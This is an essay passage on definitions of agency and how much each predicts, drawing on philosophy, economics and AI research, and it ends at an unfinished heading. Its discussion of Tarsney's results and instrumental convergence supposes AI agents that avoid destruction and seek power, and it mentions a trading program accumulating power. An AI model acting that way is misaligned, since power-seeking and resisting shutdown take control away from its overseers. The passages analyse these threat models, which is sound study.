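# Broad and narrow definitions of agency, and what each can predict

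## Behavioural and cognitive criteria for agency

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings towards some end. People are the standard example, but researchers also apply the word to bacteria, companies, chess programs and language models, and they disagree about how many of these are agents. The disagreement matters in practice because people who call something an agent are usually predicting something about it. For example, a system that really pursues a goal should try another route when the first is blocked. Whether that prediction is sound depends on which definition of agency the speaker had in mind.

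The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in the broadest sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because any two things in causal contact act on each other. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for beings that act intentionally. Many of the definitions in between are either behavioural or cognitive, and a few ordinary concepts are enough to distinguish the two.

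### Belief, desire, goal, policy and utility

Janine takes her umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) used a shorter version of this sentence in *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of research on software agents, to show how readily people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. Janine's belief guides her action and her desire motivates it, but the two also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. As Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Inference*, a belief is meant to match the world, while a desire is meant to make the world match it. Janine ought to revise her belief if the sky clears, but if she gets soaked, nothing is wrong with her desire and she ought to find shelter.

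Neither state produces the action alone. Someone who expects rain and enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home.

Her goal is the outcome she pursues, here to arrive dry. Goals are harder to identify than this example suggests. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse running towards some cheese aims to get that piece, to get any piece, or to end its hunger. Similarly, Janine may want to keep herself dry or only to protect her suit, and an observer would have to see how she behaves in old clothes to find out. A system's own goal can also differ from the purpose it was built for. For example, a pocket calculator is built to do sums, but few people would conclude that it wants to do them.

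A policy is the complete rule that connects situations with actions. Janine's policy covers what she would do under every combination of forecast, sky and destination, including combinations she will never face. If a policy involves chance, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy can exist without anyone having written it down.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose Janine's is 10 for arriving dry with her hands free, 8 for arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for arriving soaked. If she puts the probability of rain at *p*, taking the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, so she does better to take it whenever *p* is above 0.2. A neighbour who gives arriving soaked a 5, but otherwise has the same utilities, should take hers only when *p* is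 above 0.4. An observer who sees both women leave with umbrellas cannot tell from that alone whether either of them is nearly sure of rain or hates getting wet, because many combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action.

### The two families

Whether a system meets a behavioural criterion depends only on its policy, meaning what it does or would do in given circumstances, so two systems with the same policy must both pass or both fail. A cognitive criterion requires particular internal states or processes, such as a stored goal or a comparison of plans, so it can distinguish between two systems with the same policy.

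Two machines could each hand Janine her umbrella on exactly the mornings when she would have taken it herself. The first estimates the chance of rain, looks up her ranking of outcomes and works out which action is better. The second uses a table in which its maker has entered an action for every possible set of readings. Because the machines behave identically, a behavioural criterion for agency classifies them the same way, but only the first can meet a cognitive criterion that requires comparing outcomes.

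The best-known behavioural approach is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A cognitive example often used in AI safety is Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Some writers, including Rajcic and Søgaard, prefer the term "mechanistic" to "cognitive". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* also uses "mechanistic", to cover how an agent represents and uses its goal.

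The main reason to look inside a system is that it may have a goal and fail to reach it. A chess beginner who is trying hard to win and a strong player who is trying to lose may both lose every game, and we can't tell them apart from their results alone. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this objection to behavioural measures that score a system by how close it comes to the best possible conduct, because such measures can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. A behavioural test can partly address this problem by first measuring what the system is able to do and then observing whether it uses that ability. Knowing how the system selects its moves would help most in the cases that this test can't settle.

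The argument for purely behavioural criteria is that people care about consequences. On this view, whether a machine is safe depends on what it does, so the concept of goal-directedness used to judge its safety should depend only on what it does. This conclusion does not follow, because a goal may be one of several causes of behaviour. In that case, it belongs among the internal states that produce the behaviour, even though only the behaviour can hurt anyone.

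Behavioural criteria for agency are often broad and cognitive criteria often narrow, but the reverse is also possible. A digital thermostat stores its target temperature as a number, so it meets a cognitive criterion that requires only a stored goal. A behavioural criterion that required competent long-range planning in unfamiliar surroundings would exclude almost everything.

### The belief-desire theory of action

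The most influential cognitive criterion comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, its central notion is the "primary reason", a belief paired with a desire or other "pro-attitude". A pro-attitude is anything that disposes a person favourably towards a kind of action, from an urge to a sense of duty. If Janine takes an umbrella, for example, her primary reason could be her wish to stay dry and her belief that taking the umbrella is a way to do so.

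Davidson added that the primary reason causes the action. Janine might have two good reasons to take the umbrella, the rain and a promise to lend it to a friend, but act on only one. Both make sense of what she does, so to identify *her* reason, one has to say which one caused her to take it. Many philosophers of the time thought instead that reasons make sense of an action by fitting it into a rational pattern, and that this is different from giving its causes.

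Later philosophers built this into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, under which a being is an agent if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. Many of them, unlike the early Davidson, treat intentions as separate states, because long-term planning seems to need them. The theory includes the words "in the right way" because an intention can cause the matching movement without the person performing an action. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The encyclopedia ranks such "deviant causal chains" as the most serious difficulty for the theory. The same difficulty arises in applying the theory to an animal or a machine,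 since finding a belief, a desire and a fitting movement does not show how they are connected.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines an intentional agent as one that has beliefs and desires and can act on them in a goal-directed manner. Beliefs represent what things are like. Desires represent a target state, rank such states, or assign utilities to them, so anything from a single set point to a complete utility function could count as a desire. These conditions are easy to confuse with the paper's numbered checklist for free will, whose three items are intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and causal control.

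The item on causal control is still useful here because it makes "cause" testable. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the action would not have happened without the state, and would also have happened in similar circumstances with it. If Janine takes her umbrella because she believes it will rain, then convincing her that the day will stay fine should lead her to leave it behind. With a machine, an experimenter can sometimes change the internal state directly and observe the effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests for the related purpose of distinguishing systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about those goals.

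How many systems satisfy the belief-desire theory depends on what counts as a belief. Davidson thought that only language users have beliefs, which excludes infants and all nonhuman animals. List's definition has nearly the same wording, but he finds good reasons to view many existing AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires.

### Weak and strong agency

Computer scientists ran into the same trouble when "agent" became a popular label for software. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that it would become a "noise" term and separated two uses. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties. It has autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, so it can exchange messages with other agents or with people. It is reactive, so it perceives its environment and responds in good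 time. It is also pro-active, which means it takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They offer an ordinary Unix background process as a simple picture of something that could have all four properties.

In the strong sense, an agent has these properties and is also "either conceptualised or implemented" with concepts more usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that an agent needs at least one "information attitude", such as belief, and at least one "pro-attitude", such as desire, which is the same pair Davidson uses.

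The "either ... or" covers two different situations. Conceptualising a program in terms of beliefs means choosing a way to describe it, while implementing it in those terms means giving it data structures that function as beliefs. Only implementation guarantees that the program has internal states to which a cognitive criterion can apply. The weak sense also mixes behavioural and cognitive criteria, since autonomy includes control over internal state, and pro-activeness presupposes goals without explaining what having a goal involves.

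Wilson and colleagues say that AI research inherited the weak sense of agency, which emphasises autonomy and goal-directedness, and they think this was a mistake. A robot may be highly autonomous on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space, so a single scale of autonomy leaves out much of what one would want to know. They propose returning to Davidson and requiring that an agent's actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from a model of the world, and can be causally explained by those beliefs and desires.

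*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) argues that neither of two theories of agency, one narrow and one broad, can distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. Under Davidson's narrow theory, Longin argues, no current artificial system is an agent, because its representations come from its designers rather than from the system itself. The broad theory is the "minimal agency" of Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to be distinct from its environment and to actively regulate its exchanges with that environment according to its own norms. A bacterium meets these criteria, and Longin concludes that all AI systems do too.

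Barandiaran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their minimal agency involves metabolic self-maintenance, which artificial systems lack. The disagreement is largely about the norms. Longin describes these as generated by the system itself, but then accepts goals that programmers put in. That looks too generous, particularly as Longin rejects designer-given states when applying Davidson's theory. On the stricter reading, the definition includes bacteria but excludes every current computer, which is a good reason not to rank all definitions of agency on a single scale from broad to narrow.

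### Instrumentalism and realism

Suppose the machine in Janine's hallway has worked faultlessly for a year, and we say that it believes this morning that it will rain. For an instrumentalist, having beliefs and desires is just a matter of behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing them, so if the attribution predicts well, there is no further fact to discover. For a realist, the machine has the belief only if it has internal states of the right kind, with the right content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters of the standard theory of action assume some form of realism.

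The instrumentalist needs more than a fitting description to call a system an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler, mechanistic one. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore keep the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs, desires and the like. This criterion excludes the light switch, but which workable description is simplest may depend on how much the person describing the system knows about it. The fact that such descriptions come naturally doesn't show that a system is an agent either, because people ascribe desires and intentions even to animated objects, as psychologists have known since Heider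 and Simmel's work of 1944.

Realists and instrumentalists count different things as evidence of belief. If an engineer opens the hallway machine and finds the long table, a realist who thinks that beliefs must take part in inference has direct evidence that the machine has no beliefs, whatever its record. For an instrumentalist, the table matters only if it changes predictions of the machine's behaviour, for instance because it has no entry for hail. Suppose the engineer then opens an erratic machine and finds a component that accurately tracks the chance of rain, though the rest of the machine often does not use it. The realist now has at least a candidate for a belief, but the instrumentalist has no evidence of one yet, because the machine is no easier to predict.

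List holds that a realist about agency can learn from behaviour. If a system is well explained as an intentional agent, and especially if no other kind of explanation works, that is evidence that it really is one, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence for gravity. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. On this view, a behavioural test can support a cognitive claim, but it can also mislead.

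Rajcic and Søgaard, by contrast, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well some formal model of agents and goals fits the system. Examining the system's internals does not avoid the problem, in their view, because researchers who train a probe (a small model that reads chosen information from a network's internal activity) must first decide which systems to use as examples of goal-directedness. These choices do affect the result, but the measurement may still be objective, since measurements of temperature also rest on a theory of what the thermometer responds to.

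Realists do not agree on which internal states agency requires. An animal that heads for water may have a desire that represents drinking, or it may have only a drive, a more basic mechanism that needs no representation. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that drives sometimes explain behaviour just as well as desires do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems on the instrumentalist view, but it is far from obvious whether they can have it on the realist view.

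### Scope and predictive power

Definitions with so little in common can be compared by scope and predictive power. A definition's scope is the range of systems that satisfy it. The predictive power of a claim about a system is how much possible behaviour the claim rules out, especially in conditions that nobody has yet observed, and how often the claim is right. A forecast of rain at three o'clock will sometimes be wrong, but it rules out a great deal, unlike a forecast that tomorrow will be either wet or dry, which is never wrong because it rules nothing out.

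A claim can "rule out" a behaviour in the weaker sense of making it less likely. AI Impacts discusses whether the idea that agents maximise expected utility has any content, and points out that a claim can be informative merely by changing the probabilities of different behaviours. For example, if Janine wants to stay dry, she is less likely to walk into a storm without an umbrella, though she might still do so if she forgot it.

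Predicting what Janine will do depends mostly on knowing what she believes and wants. An observer who knows only that she is an agent can predict very little about her behaviour tomorrow morning, but one who knows that she wants to stay dry and expects rain can predict a good deal more. When researchers ask what a definition of agency predicts, they may mean what follows from a system meeting the definition, or what follows from the details, such as its particular beliefs and wants, and the answers can differ.

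A definition of agency that covers more kinds of system may predict less about each one. Requiring particular beliefs, desires or planning processes should make a definition more predictive, but it would then apply to fewer systems.

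## When a narrower definition predicts more, and when it does not

Suppose we define an agent as anything that acts on its surroundings towards some end, and someone proposes that an agent must also be able to plan. Everything that meets the new definition also meets the old one, so whatever is true of all the old agents is true of all the new ones. More may be true of all the new ones, because any agents that cannot plan are excluded. Adding a condition to a definition therefore preserves everything that followed from it and may add more, but the definition may apply to fewer things.

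Adding a condition to the definition of agency improves our predictions of behaviour only if the agents that meet it behave differently from those that don't. The ability to plan clearly qualifies, since a planner will sometimes move away from what it wants in order to reach it later. If we instead required agents to consist largely of carbon, we would exclude every computer and could infer that agents burn, but we could infer nothing about their choices. Most of the carbon-based agents we know of do look for food, but they do so because they are animals, so "animal" would be a better condition than "carbon-based".

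The effect of narrowing a definition is less straightforward for claims about what agents usually do, and most useful predictions are of this kind. Suppose 90% of the rats in a laboratory run to food when they see it, but only half of those that have just eaten do. If we narrow the class to rats that have just eaten, our forecast for them changes from 90% to 50%, which is more accurate but much less definite. We also have fewer cases to learn from, because an experimenter who has watched a thousand rats may have watched only a dozen just after a meal.

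### Two sources of prediction

A class-based prediction uses only the fact that something is an agent. For example, we can expect a stranger hurrying through a railway station to look for another way round if she finds a gate locked. An attribution-based prediction also uses a claim about what that agent wants and believes. If the stranger wants to get to Leeds and believes that the train leaves from platform 4, we can predict that she will be on platform 4 in five minutes.

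People easily credit a definition of agency with successes that came from knowing the agent's goals. Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, found this mistake in economics and political science, where researchers often explain behaviour by assuming that people are rational. A choice is "substantively" rational if it best serves a person's goals in her actual situation. It is "procedurally" rational if she reached it by a method as good as her knowledge and reasoning ability allow. In either case, we cannot predict her choice just by assuming that she is rational. For a substantively rational choice, we also need to know her goals and her situation. For a procedurally rational one, we need to know her goals, what she knows, how she understands the situation, and what she can work out from it.

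Simon's main example is the business cycle. In Keynes's theory, workers mistake their money wage for its purchasing power. In Robert Lucas's rival theory, businesspeople mistake a general rise in prices for a change in their own industry. Both theories otherwise use fairly orthodox economics, and Simon argues that each produces a cycle only because the theorist adds a specific false belief. The assumption of rationality still has a role, because a false belief about wages affects the economy only if workers act on it. But economists can use that assumption only to predict actions from beliefs and goals, not to work out what those beliefs and goals are.

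*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers a case about as favourable as possible to prediction from class membership alone. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. We know nothing about its final goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Power here is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

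Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that leaves open everything another option does and something more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is an example. With some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can produce whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too. We can therefore expect most agents of this kind to avoid destruction, whatever they want.

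Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no ranking of all possible options by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. In a version of the proof with four outcomes, the agent has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

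Suppose the agent is easy to please and gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Striking out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from striking out a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the probability of the good one. The two agents choose differently, so we would need to know something about their goals to predict what either will do.

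Knowing an agent's class predicts more about its behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney argues that this chance would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, knowing an agent's class may predict little. The definition of an agent is the same in both cases, so how much it predicts depends partly on the circumstances.

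*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to inferring that agents will pursue something because it would help achieve most goals, as many informal versions of the argument do. Agents have several goals, and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. For instance, money would help with most of what people want, yet many turn down a better-paid job to stay near their friends. Tarsney's utility function avoids this faulty inference because it already weighs all of an agent's goals together, but when an option has both advantages and disadvantages, the theorems often don't determine whether the agent will choose it. They also apply only to systems that maximise expected utility over outcomes. This is a real restriction, even though any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can define the outcomes however we like.

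### Ten choices between left and right

We can calculate the value of a more specific claim exactly in a simple case. An animal chooses between left and right ten times, with food on one side each time, and we record its choices. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. If we claim only that the animal is an agent, and that agents may do anything, we have no reason to favour any sequence, so we can give each a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

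A bolder observer claims that the animal heads for the food 90% of the time, independently on each trial. Under this claim, a particular sequence of nine correct choices and one wrong one has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039.

| Correct choices | Probability of one such sequence under the 90% claim | Compared with 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 357 times more |
| 9 | 0.039 | 40 times more |
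| 8 | 0.0043 | 4.4 times more |
| 7 | 0.00048 | 2 times less |
| 5 | 0.000006 | 165 times less |

Each correct choice multiplies the bold observer's advantage by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each wrong choice divides it by 5. She comes out ahead of the person who committed to nothing if the animal chooses correctly at least eight times out of ten, but does far worse if it chooses correctly only five times. A narrower claim, that the animal heads for the food 99% of the time, would increase her advantage more with each correct choice and reduce it more with each mistake. Her advantage would be a factor of 926 after a perfect record but only about 9 after a single mistake, much less than the 90% claim would give her with the same record.

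The 90% claim is an attribution because it specifies the animal's goal. A purely class-based claim can also help us predict what the animal will do, but only after we have seen it choose. Suppose we know that the animal has a steady goal and acts on it 90% of the time, but the goal is equally likely to be reaching the food or avoiding it. The probability that it goes to the food on its first choice is then 50%. If it goes to the food once, the probability that it will do so again rises to 82%, and after two such choices in a row it rises to 89%.

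This class-based claim gives the whole sequence, with its nine correct choices, a probability about 20 times 1/1,024, which is half the improvement the observer got by naming the goal in advance. Not knowing the goal only halves the improvement because there were just two candidates. With a thousand equally likely goals, it could reduce the improvement by a factor of up to a thousand, and the observer might have to watch for much longer before she could predict anything. Knowing that the system belongs to the class still helps her, because if its goal is steady, its past behavior is evidence about its future behavior.

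None of these figures shows that the animal wants food. If the food was always on the left, an animal with a habit of turning left would produce the same sequence, and a claim about its habit would score exactly as well as a claim about its desire. The experimenter would have to move the food to tell habit from desire. Bayesian methods that compare descriptions of a system as an agent and as a mere device use the same arithmetic.

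### Breadth and looking inside

Since a cognitive definition can be broad and a behavioural one narrow, all four combinations are possible.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural** | It responds to changes in its surroundings. A thermostat and a bacterium qualify. | It can run a household for a month in a town it has never seen. Many adults qualify, and no insect does. |
| **Cognitive** | It has an internal state that tracks something in the world. A thermostat and a bacterium qualify again. | It recognises reasons as reasons and decides between options on that basis. Most adults qualify, and probably few animals. |

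*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) gives one of the broad cognitive definitions. It requires an agent to model its environment, but even a simple classification of information from the environment counts as modelling. A street lamp that sorts light levels into day and night would seem to qualify. Finding the required state inside the lamp would tell us almost nothing that we didn't already know from watching it at dusk.

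A narrow behavioural definition has a different weakness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that circumstances can stop a system from doing what it is otherwise capable of. A brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its intentions. The household test would wrongly exclude a paralysed adult unless we asked what she would do if she could use her limbs.

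The same paper argues that similar behaviour can hide different mechanisms. It compares agents that maximise a reward with agents driven to explore as wide a range of actions and paths as possible. The exploring agents can perform just as well, but their behaviour is far more varied. This makes the comparison a weaker case for examining mechanisms than it seems. Scores alone would not reveal the difference between the two kinds of agent, but an experimenter could find it by recording their routes, without examining their mechanisms.

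### How wide the definition should be

In *Intentional agency*, the philosopher Lilian O'Brien (2019) considers a broad category of agents that includes any creature that behaves purposefully and whose behaviour is guided, and partly explained, by states that represent things. Bees seem to qualify, if the state by which a bee registers nearby nectar represents the nectar. But O'Brien doubts that a category running from bees to adult humans who plan, value things and judge options morally would support many interesting generalisations. To answer most questions about its members, we would have to divide it into smaller categories.

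O'Brien therefore tries adding conditions. A bee might sense nectar behind a barrier it can't get past, and keep flying at the barrier whatever the evidence. To exclude such a bee, O'Brien requires the capacity to respond flexibly to obstacles. That capacity seems to depend on the creature rationally revising its information, and on its having desires (or something like them) that can lose their force when it learns that it can't get what it wants. These conditions help with prediction because they imply that a creature will sometimes give up or try another way. O'Brien requires only the capacity for flexible behaviour, because people with compulsions also repeat useless actions and O'Brien wants to count them as agents. As a result, a single failure to adapt doesn't show that a creature isn't an agent.

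A further condition could make agents harder to predict. O'Brien suggests that an agent needs some causal independence from the desires that its biology or its designer gave it. One example is a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. An engineer who knew the design could have predicted a simpler machine with certainty, but can give only odds for this one. The extra condition does have a consequence, namely that the design won't fully settle what the system does, and that is of little help in working out what it will do. (O'Brien does not think that chance is enough for agency, and goes on to ask whether the computer *itself* controls its behaviour.)

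Despite these doubts, O'Brien tentatively defends a fairly general category. O'Brien compares a cat who retreats from stalking a pigeon because a dog frightens her with a child who stops reaching for an apple because she thinks it would be wrong to take it from her friend. Only the child recognises reasons and chooses between options, but O'Brien would use those abilities to define a subcategory of agents and still count cats, children and adults as agents. They all have a first-person perspective, meaning that there is something it is like to be each of them and that how things feel helps to guide what they do.

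Requiring that an agent have feelings may not help us predict behaviour any more than requiring that it be made of carbon. O'Brien allows that there might be "zombie" agents, with states that work like our beliefs and desires but feel like nothing, and we could predict such an agent just as well as one with feelings. The condition may still be useful for other purposes. It helps us understand why a hungry creature reaches for food, because we know what hunger is like. It would also matter a great deal to anyone asking what we owe the creature, and moral entitlements are among the generalisations O'Brien hopes the category of agent will support.

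In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit prefer explanations that show us the best ways to predict and intervene in a given context over explanations that identify the most basic factors at work. According to List's *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often requires us to attribute intentional states to groups as well as to individuals. An analyst predicting whether a company will close a factory may do better by asking what the company wants than by modelling each of its directors, let alone their neurons.

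Critics of group agency reply that treating a group as an agent can hide what its members are doing. Rules meant to keep a group's judgements consistent may give members a reason to misreport their own views, so that the group reaches the conclusion they prefer. The group's official beliefs then depend on who is voting strategically, and may change abruptly when a few members' interests do. An observer who studied the members might predict this change, but one who attributed beliefs to the group would not. By List and Pettit's own standard, this counts against treating such a group as an agent, at least when the members have strong reasons to vote strategically. The objection doesn't apply to groups whose conduct stays the same as individual members come and go.

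Some writers on AI risk would rather ascribe agency too widely than miss a dangerous system, because mistaking a harmless program for an agent wastes some effort, while overlooking a real agent could be disastrous. This is a good argument for using a broad definition to decide which systems to examine, but it helps less in deciding which of them are dangerous. A highly capable agent whose goal is to remain under human control might never seek influence, while a program that is very good at trading shares but lacks that goal could accumulate power. To tell them apart, an examiner has to find out what each system is trying to do.

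Others think the word "agent" has already become too broad to be useful. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One describes language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other describes systems that learn games such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Bent argues that this looseness could mislead policymakers and makes research harder to compare, because designers of tests for "agents" make different assumptions about what an agent is.

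Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep and update some representation of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't meet these requirements. Systems that do are then graded on five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Some researchers prefer a broad definition because a strict one might stifle creativity and exclude valuable work. Bent replies that the present breadth does more harm than good, and that graded scales preserve some flexibility.

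Bent's complaint is mainly about communication, and a definition can improve communication without predicting anything. If everyone agreed to define agents as things made of carbon, nobody would be confused about which systems were agents. The proposal is also inconsistent. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they can't learn, but learning is not among the three requirements. Bent also counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, though it can't improve with experience either.

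The same definition covers that vacuum cleaner and a hypothetical system that conducts scientific research on its own, so we can predict little about what either will do just from knowing that it meets the definition. The grades are more informative. For example, the vacuum cleaner's owner can infer from its low grade for learning that if it got stuck under the sofa today, it will probably get stuck there again tomorrow.

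## Utility maximisation and other criteria that almost any system meets

Economists and AI researchers often define a rational agent as a system that maximises expected utility. How much this definition excludes depends on what the utility function can assign numbers to. If it can assign them to complete histories, which include every action the system takes, then all behaviour meets the definition, including choices people make that serve nothing they want.

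### A utility function for any policy

Every deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes exactly one action in each situation, maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to every history (a full record of what the system observes and does) in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. A system that follows the policy always produces a history worth 1, however its surroundings respond, so its expected utility is 1. No other policy can do better, because no history is worth more than 1.

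The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses nearly the same construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, but gives a point for each prescribed action instead of a single point for the whole history. His version covers a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent whose response to every history was chosen at random beforehand.

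If a policy involves chance, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history it might produce. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between left and right then maximises expected utility, but so does one that always goes left, so the utility function does not determine the probability of each choice.

We need the complete policy before we can write any of these functions down, so the function adds nothing to what we already know about the system's behaviour. For example, we can't fill in which responses to a push earn a 1 until we know how the robot will respond. In the earlier example of ten choices between left and right, each of the 1,024 sequences maximises a function of this kind, so an observer learns nothing from being told that the animal maximises one. The function also doesn't show how the system works, since many different pairings of a goal with a planning method produce the same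 policy.

### What a shopper's choices can rule out

The definition again rules out some behaviour if we restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose a buyer has £4 to spend on apples and pears, and we observe her on two days. We assume that her utility function is the same on both days, depends only on the fruit she takes home, and always increases with more fruit.

| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | She could have bought |
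|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £2 | 2 pears | 2 apples and 1 pear |
| £2 | £1 | 2 apples | 1 apple and 2 pears |

On the first day she chose two pears over two apples and a pear, so two pears must be at least as good as that, and therefore better than two apples alone. On the second day she chose two apples over an apple and two pears, so by the same reasoning two apples must be better than two pears. No fixed utility function can fit both choices.

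The conflict disappears if we drop any one of the assumptions. If her utility can depend on prices, she may like expensive fruit. If it can depend on the date, she may want pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday. If we don't assume that more fruit is better, she may be indifferent between all the bundles.

With these assumptions, we can make a prediction from the first purchase alone. Suppose the shop sells fractions of a fruit and she spends all her money. On the second day she must then buy more than one and a third pears, because buying that many or fewer would contradict her first choice. This excludes a third of her options. But two days make a weak test. A buyer who picked at random from the combinations that use up her money would contradict herself only if she bought no more than one and a third of the cheaper fruit on both days. The chance of that is 1/3 on each day, so she would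 pass eight times out of nine.

Economists test longer records with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A bundle *x* is revealed preferred to a bundle *y* if the buyer chose *x* when she could have afforded *y*, or if a chain of such choices leads from *x* to *y*. GARP requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, she never chose *y* when *x* would have cost less than she spent. Our buyer violates GARP because each of her bundles is revealed preferred to the other, and she spent £4 on each when the other would have cost only £2.

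The economist Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that a finite record of purchases passes this test exactly when some fixed utility function, in which more is better, makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford. An equivalent condition is that we can find a utility level *U* and a positive number *λ* for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*

*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × (cost of bundle *j* at prices *i* − cost of bundle *i* at prices *i*).

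Here *λ* is roughly what an extra pound would have been worth to her at the time. In our example the other bundle always costs £2 less, so we would need *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2*λ*₁ and also *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2*λ*₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. The theorem also shows that if any function of this kind fits the purchases, one with diminishing returns fits them too, so no finite record of this sort could show that a buyer's returns don't diminish.

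Real people usually pass, or come close. In an experiment published in 2002, the economists James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another person at various rates of exchange. About nine in ten never violated GARP. Most of the students faced eight choices, and someone choosing at random would have passed that test about a fifth of the time. Longer tests are harder to pass by luck, but they also give people more chances to contradict themselves. In a 2007 study, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 93 students 50 investment choices each and scored them on an index that equals 1 for perfect consistency and falls as the contradictions become more costly. The students averaged about 0.95 and simulated random choosers about 0.6.

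A system can satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) without comparing any options. Suppose a machine always spends half its money on apples and half on pears. Its purchases maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, so they satisfy GARP at any prices, though the machine never calculates that product or ranks one bundle above another. Similarly, when researchers fit a utility function to a language model's choices, a good fit does not by itself show that the model compares options.

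### Choices between gambles

The buyer knows what she will get for her money. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with given probabilities. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
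- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

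People violate these conditions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most of their subjects preferred a certain prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, and that most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with every probability divided by four, so someone who makes both choices violates independence, and no utility function over amounts of money fits her choices.

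Someone could defend her choices as rational by saying that winning nothing feels worse when she has just turned down a certain prize. If we count that as a separate outcome with a lower utility, both of her choices may maximise expected utility. This is the same step as letting the shopper's utility depend on prices. It may correctly describe a particular person, but if we allow it whenever a choice doesn't fit, the four conditions don't rule out any choices.

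### Can a money pump make an agent coherent?

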